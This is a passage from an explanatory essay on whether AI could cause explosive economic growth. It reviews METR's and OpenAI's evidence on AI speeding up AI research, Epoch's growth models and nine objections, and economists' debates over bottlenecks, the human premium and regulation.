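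Davidson's three-year estimate covers only cognitive tasks, however, and the takeoff ends when AI could readily do all of them, even if regulators or customers won't let it. A hospital's ban on AI would therefore affect growth but not the length of the takeoff. The estimate also doesn't cover when robots will be able to do physical work such as building houses. A short takeoff in cognitive work therefore doesn't refute Ramani and Wang's view that growth is highly unlikely to speed up greatly without progress in physical work.

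Davidson had offered a partial answer in his exchange with Benjamin Jones. He noted that skilled workers earn far more than unskilled ones, and suggested that AI could make ordinary workers much more productive by guiding them in real time. A novice guided this way might well wire a house correctly. But guidance wouldn't speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete, and it would raise productivity only once, to the level of the best workers, unless robots or better methods followed.

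### AI research in 2026

Evidence from 2026 bears mainly on the first half of Ramani and Wang's "narrow path" argument, the claim that AI research would be hard to automate.

A team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It tentatively credited AI with 80% of the company's recent doubling in pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. At the low end, there was hardly any acceleration to credit to AI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating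 further over the next year.

AI can speed up research once without starting a runaway loop, which requires each improvement to bring the next one closer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Whether it compounds may depend on computing power.

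AI researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train the final model. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looked at research compute. He argued that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. When he counts those chips separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

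Tadepalli illustrates this with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times as much labour with the same chips makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. If a research feedback loop needs ever more chips, it can run no faster than companies can build factories and power stations, so the physical bottlenecks in the essay apply again.

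A comparison like the one in Davidson's growth condition determines whether software could keep accelerating without more chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and a 1% improvement in software lets the same chips run 1% more AI researchers. By Greenblatt's formula, research output rises by 0.55%. With the φ of 0.85 that Davidson reports for machine-learning software, the next improvement takes 0.15% more research than the last, so progress accelerates. Progress would slow if φ were below 0.45.

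This calculation is rough because its numbers come from different sources, which may not measure software the same way. Greenblatt's formula also assumes an elasticity of one, so extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments, though less and less efficiently. With an elasticity below one, a fixed supply of chips would eventually cap the pace of research, as pipetting does in Ramani and Wang's example. Scarce computing power would certainly slow a software feedback loop, but we can't tell from these figures whether it would stop one.

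OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) shows how uneven automation still is. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of difficult coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

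*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September its agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked. If all of that work were as useful as the researchers' own and nothing else held it up, research would go four times as fast. OpenAI didn't claim that, and warned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that AI research has "many potential bottlenecks" and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measurements of coding and experiments. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

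All this makes the first step toward explosive growth look much more plausible than it did in 2023. AI is already speeding up AI research despite the hurdles that Ramani and Wang listed, although people still do essential parts of the work. Bottlenecks clearly remain, but they don't seem to have prevented the pace of research at Anthropic from doubling.

The second part, from better AI to a transformed economy, has not been tested in a comparable way. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers and concerns a company that sells software. Outside AI companies, one indicator to watch is the share of income going to capital. To reach Davidson's tipping point, it would have to rise from about 40% to more than 75%, both in research and in the production of everything else. Faster progress inside Anthropic or OpenAI won't raise that share much until other businesses start replacing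 workers with AI.

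## Epoch's 2023 review of the arguments for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider most of the objections that Ramani and Wang had raised three months earlier, but they weren't replying to the essay and never cite it. They wanted to build on Davidson's growth report, and Davidson gave them feedback. Their general complaint is that people who doubt explosive growth rarely work out how much growth a bottleneck would still allow.

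### Three arguments for explosive growth

The first argument is close to Davidson's. Growth accelerates if r + d > 1, where r is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1%, and d is the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1% more of every input it can accumulate. In American data, r is about 0.32, so d has to exceed 0.68. Davidson's threshold was higher, at 0.75, because research in his model depends on the number of machines, while Erdil and Besiroglu make it depend on spending, which also rises when better technology makes the economy richer.

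Their second argument is that if AI can do a worker's job, companies can add workers by buying chips, even without any new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu took an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and put the cost of matching it at about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output, as Western countries have often done, would grow by 30% a year just by adding chips and other equipment.

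That result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the same formula gives growth of only about 6%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that chips hardly wear out. If chips and other equipment wear out at about 30% a year, the economy would have to invest 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have. However, chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would reduce the cost of a digital worker to one-sixteenth after a decade.

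The third argument is the most relevant to the essay because it allows for people remaining essential. Suppose an economy has 100 equally large tasks with one worker on each, and more of one task can't make up for less of another. If AI does 90 of the tasks for free, all 100 workers can move to the other ten. Each of those tasks then has ten workers instead of one, and the economy produces ten times as much. In general, if AI takes over a share s of the work, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

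The gain is larger if some tasks can partly make up for others. With an elasticity of substitution σ below one, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a gain of [1/(1 − s)]^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Share of work AI does | Gain if σ = 0 | Yearly growth if that takes ten years | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 15% | 7.2 times | 16 times |
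| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 720 times | 10,000 times |

A tenfold gain over ten years is almost explosive, but the growth stops once the workers have moved, unless AI takes over more tasks. A boom can therefore happen despite bottlenecks, though they can still end it. The speed of automation matters as much as its extent, since the same tenfold gain over 40 years is only 6% a year.

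### Whether the essay lacks numbers

The complaint about missing numbers is fair. Ramani and Wang never estimate how much work AI would not take over or how quickly it would take over the rest, and the size of the boom depends mostly on those two things.

They do note that housing, energy, transport and healthcare made up over a third of American GDP. If AI could do everything in the rest of the economy but nothing in those industries, and nothing could substitute for them, output would roughly triple. Over ten years, that would mean growth of about 12% a year, far above the historical rate and transformative by the essay's definition. Over 30 years, it would mean less than 4% a year, which would be easy to mistake for a good run of ordinary growth.

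Erdil and Besiroglu's own argument has gaps. They admit they have no good information about the share of tasks that would resist automation. Their formula also sets no limit on AI's work, although they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. Finally, the formula assumes that displaced workers can move to the tasks people still do. If those are a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third, output rises eightfold when everyone moves, but only twofold when nobody can.

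### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu then judged how likely each of nine objections was to block explosive growth, assuming that AI becomes able to do most or all human work.

| Objection | Likely to block explosive growth? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | The gains would be a strong reason to allow AI |
| Inputs that can't be multiplied | Unlikely | Land and energy use could still grow about a hundredfold |
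| Slow automation | Unlikely | It would probably take 40 years at most |
| AI that is hard to control | Unlikely | People would probably not have to keep enough of the work |
| Growth missing from the statistics | Unlikely | Official figures aren't usually biased |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | More AI workers could raise output anyway |
| Demand for human-made things | Very unlikely | Too small a share of the economy |
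| No acceleration from past inventions | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | The economy is still far from them |

Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is less confident than the table might suggest. They thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI reached that level, and called any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. If five of the objections were independent and each had a 13% chance of blocking explosive growth, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of them did, even if the other four had no chance. The review therefore partly supports Ramani and Wang's point that hurdles add up, though Erdil and Besiroglu thought many of them overlap because they depend on the same things, such as how easily AI's products can replace others and how useful great intelligence is.

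Epoch used history to estimate the chance that inputs that can't be multiplied would limit growth. Growth had sped up about thirtyfold since the first farmers before slow population growth held it back. Given that record, a simple statistical rule puts the chance of a new limit appearing before growth speeds up another tenfold at 40%. Epoch lowered this figure because only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. China had also sustained growth of about 10% a year for long periods and reached 15% at its peak, so expanding the stock of equipment by 30% a year would only require doubling the record.

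Those totals don't rule out limits on housing. A hundred times more built-up land wouldn't give more people a short walk to work in central London, and planning rules cause much of the delay in building. But the figures do make it unlikely that the world would run out of land or energy in the first years of a boom.

### How quickly the last tasks go

Erdil and Besiroglu argued that slow automation could still lead to explosive growth, because automating the last few tasks raises output the most. If no task can substitute for another, automating the first 1% of work raises output by about 1%, but going from 98% to 99% doubles it. If AI took over one percentage point of today's work every year, growth would be modest for most of a century and would first pass 30% a year when AI's share rose from 96% to 97%. They also thought full automation would take much less than a century. Even if it needed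 ten billion times as much training computation as the first noticeable economic effects did, they expected better chips and software to close the gap within 30 to 40 years.

Besiroglu had already debated this with Clancy in *The Great Inflection?*, which Asterisk magazine published in June 2023 and which the essay cites. They counted growth as explosive only if it lasted at least a decade. Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65% once AI could do the vast majority of human tasks, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

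Clancy repeated his argument that steady automation produces steady growth. The argument holds only if machines take over a constant share of the *remaining* tasks each year. At 1% a year, people would still do 37% of the tasks after a century. If machines instead take over one percentage point of the *original* tasks each year, people would have none left by then. Much of the disagreement is about which of these is closer to the truth.

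Clancy pointed out that machines had replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators without accelerating growth. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to keep slowing AI down, and new problems to appear as people solved old ones. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines did narrow jobs and needed costly changes around them, while one AI model could take over many tasks at once. He saw no reason why AI should still be unable to do some convenient set of tasks after a millionfold increase in computing.

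Neither Clancy nor Besiroglu could show much evidence about AI itself. Clancy pointed out that computing for AI had already grown enormously without any effect on economic growth. (Both used a figure of 100 million times in a decade, but the rate they gave, a doubling every six months, would produce growth of about a million times.) But if the last tasks to be automated matter most, the effect would come late, so the lack of an early effect is only weak evidence against a later one. The same reasoning makes Besiroglu's view hard to test before automation is nearly complete.

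They also disagreed about the time experiments take. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress, however clever the researchers are. Besiroglu suggested running many experiments at once, such as launching tens of rocket designs together instead of one a year, and using simulations to skip some tests. Running experiments at once would help most when researchers already know what they want to compare. Twenty simultaneous five-year drug trials still take five years, and researchers can't use the results of one to design another.

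Besiroglu ended the debate with a range of 25% to 75%. Three years later, Clancy wrote in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) that the two sides were still having the same debate. He described a 2022 tournament in which 89 people with strong forecasting records and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. They read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. The median forecaster's estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25%. Clancy's explanation is that people reasonably keep their initial beliefs because the arguments on both sides are weak.

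### Things people want from other people

On the "human premium", Erdil and Besiroglu guessed that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of today's tasks. With the elasticity of 0.7 that they considered realistic, output could still rise by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, it would rise by a factor of 27 to 72, which is still enough for a decade of explosive growth.

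So the human premium would have to cover far more of the economy to prevent a boom. It might, since the estimate covers today's tasks and people may want new kinds of human attention as they get richer. They may also insist on human judgement in law and politics, as Clancy suggested. But this argument depends on what share of future spending goes to human work, which the essay doesn't estimate.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo asks instead whether such work limits growth at all. He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, and divides that work into bottleneck and supplementary tasks. A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the economy does ever more of the task or an extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Otherwise it is supplementary. As computing grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck tasks, though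 it may leave some supplementary ones to people. Growth then comes from adding computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero even though people still have jobs.

Live concerts show how this distinction applies to the human premium. If nobody would ever pay more than $1,000 for a ticket, however rich they became, concerts would be supplementary, and the economy could keep growing with the same number of musicians. Concerts would be bottleneck work if people would pay ever more as they got richer. Ramani and Wang's premium keeps growing, which suggests bottleneck work. Restrepo's result doesn't apply to that work, because a computer can't supply a concert that people value for its human performers. His distinction shows that people can keep preferring human work without holding back growth, as long as there is a limit to what they will pay for it, but it doesn't refute the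 human premium.

Others dispute the assumption that computers can take over all the bottleneck work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to Restrepo's model. If even one essential physical task can't be automated, people keep doing it no matter how much computing power there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real bottleneck is people checking AI's work. Either bottleneck could matter a great deal in the long run, but the 1/(1 − s) rule applies here too. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, output can still rise tenfold before checking limits it.

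### Regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu expected limits on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Governments would want AI's economic gains and military advantage. Training would also get cheaper as algorithms improved, so enforcing a limit would take more and more surveillance. They cited England, which tried from the 1780s to keep its new industrial machines and skilled workers in the country. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and England had given up by the 1840s.

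This is a good argument that a worldwide ban on powerful AI would be hard to maintain. It's less convincing about the rules in the essay, most of which concern what people may do with a technology they already have. Nobody can put up a block of flats or run a hospital in secret, as they might train a model. Clancy's examples, including planning permission, clinical trials and professional licences, are also local rules that already work without surveillance or international agreement. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that laws could keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals, but their argument relies on the gains being large enough to overcome such laws. Whether they would be is partly a political question, which Erdil and Besiroglu list as open.

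### What Erdil and Besiroglu thought later

In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu still defended explosive growth but doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expressed similar doubts in a November 2026 discussion with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked both about a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes enormous progress on AI research with a roughly fixed supply of chips. Erdil gave it a 10% to 20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

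Erdil therefore shares some of Ramani and Wang's doubts about the "narrow path" from automated AI research to everything else. In the Epoch review, explosive growth can come from adding vast numbers of AI workers throughout the economy, even without that path. This requires chip factories, power stations and robots, so progress in robotics is especially important. Erdil expects robots to do simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

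Many economists still expect much slower growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is more reasonable and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. This conflicts with Erdil's forecast less than it seems, because 2040 is near the end of those 10 to 15 years.

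The 1/(1 − s) rule shows roughly how far apart the forecasts are. Suppose nothing could substitute for the work that isn't automated. If automation raised growth from 2% to 4.5% for 15 years, AI would have to automate about 30% of all work in that time. Raising output tenfold would require automating 90%.

Software is one of the first industries where we can compare AI's effect on a task with its effect on the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. We'd expect roughly this result if coding were a little over a third of the work behind a release and nothing could substitute for the other steps. Even unlimited code would then raise releases by less than 60%, unless AI also took over steps such as testing and deciding what to build.
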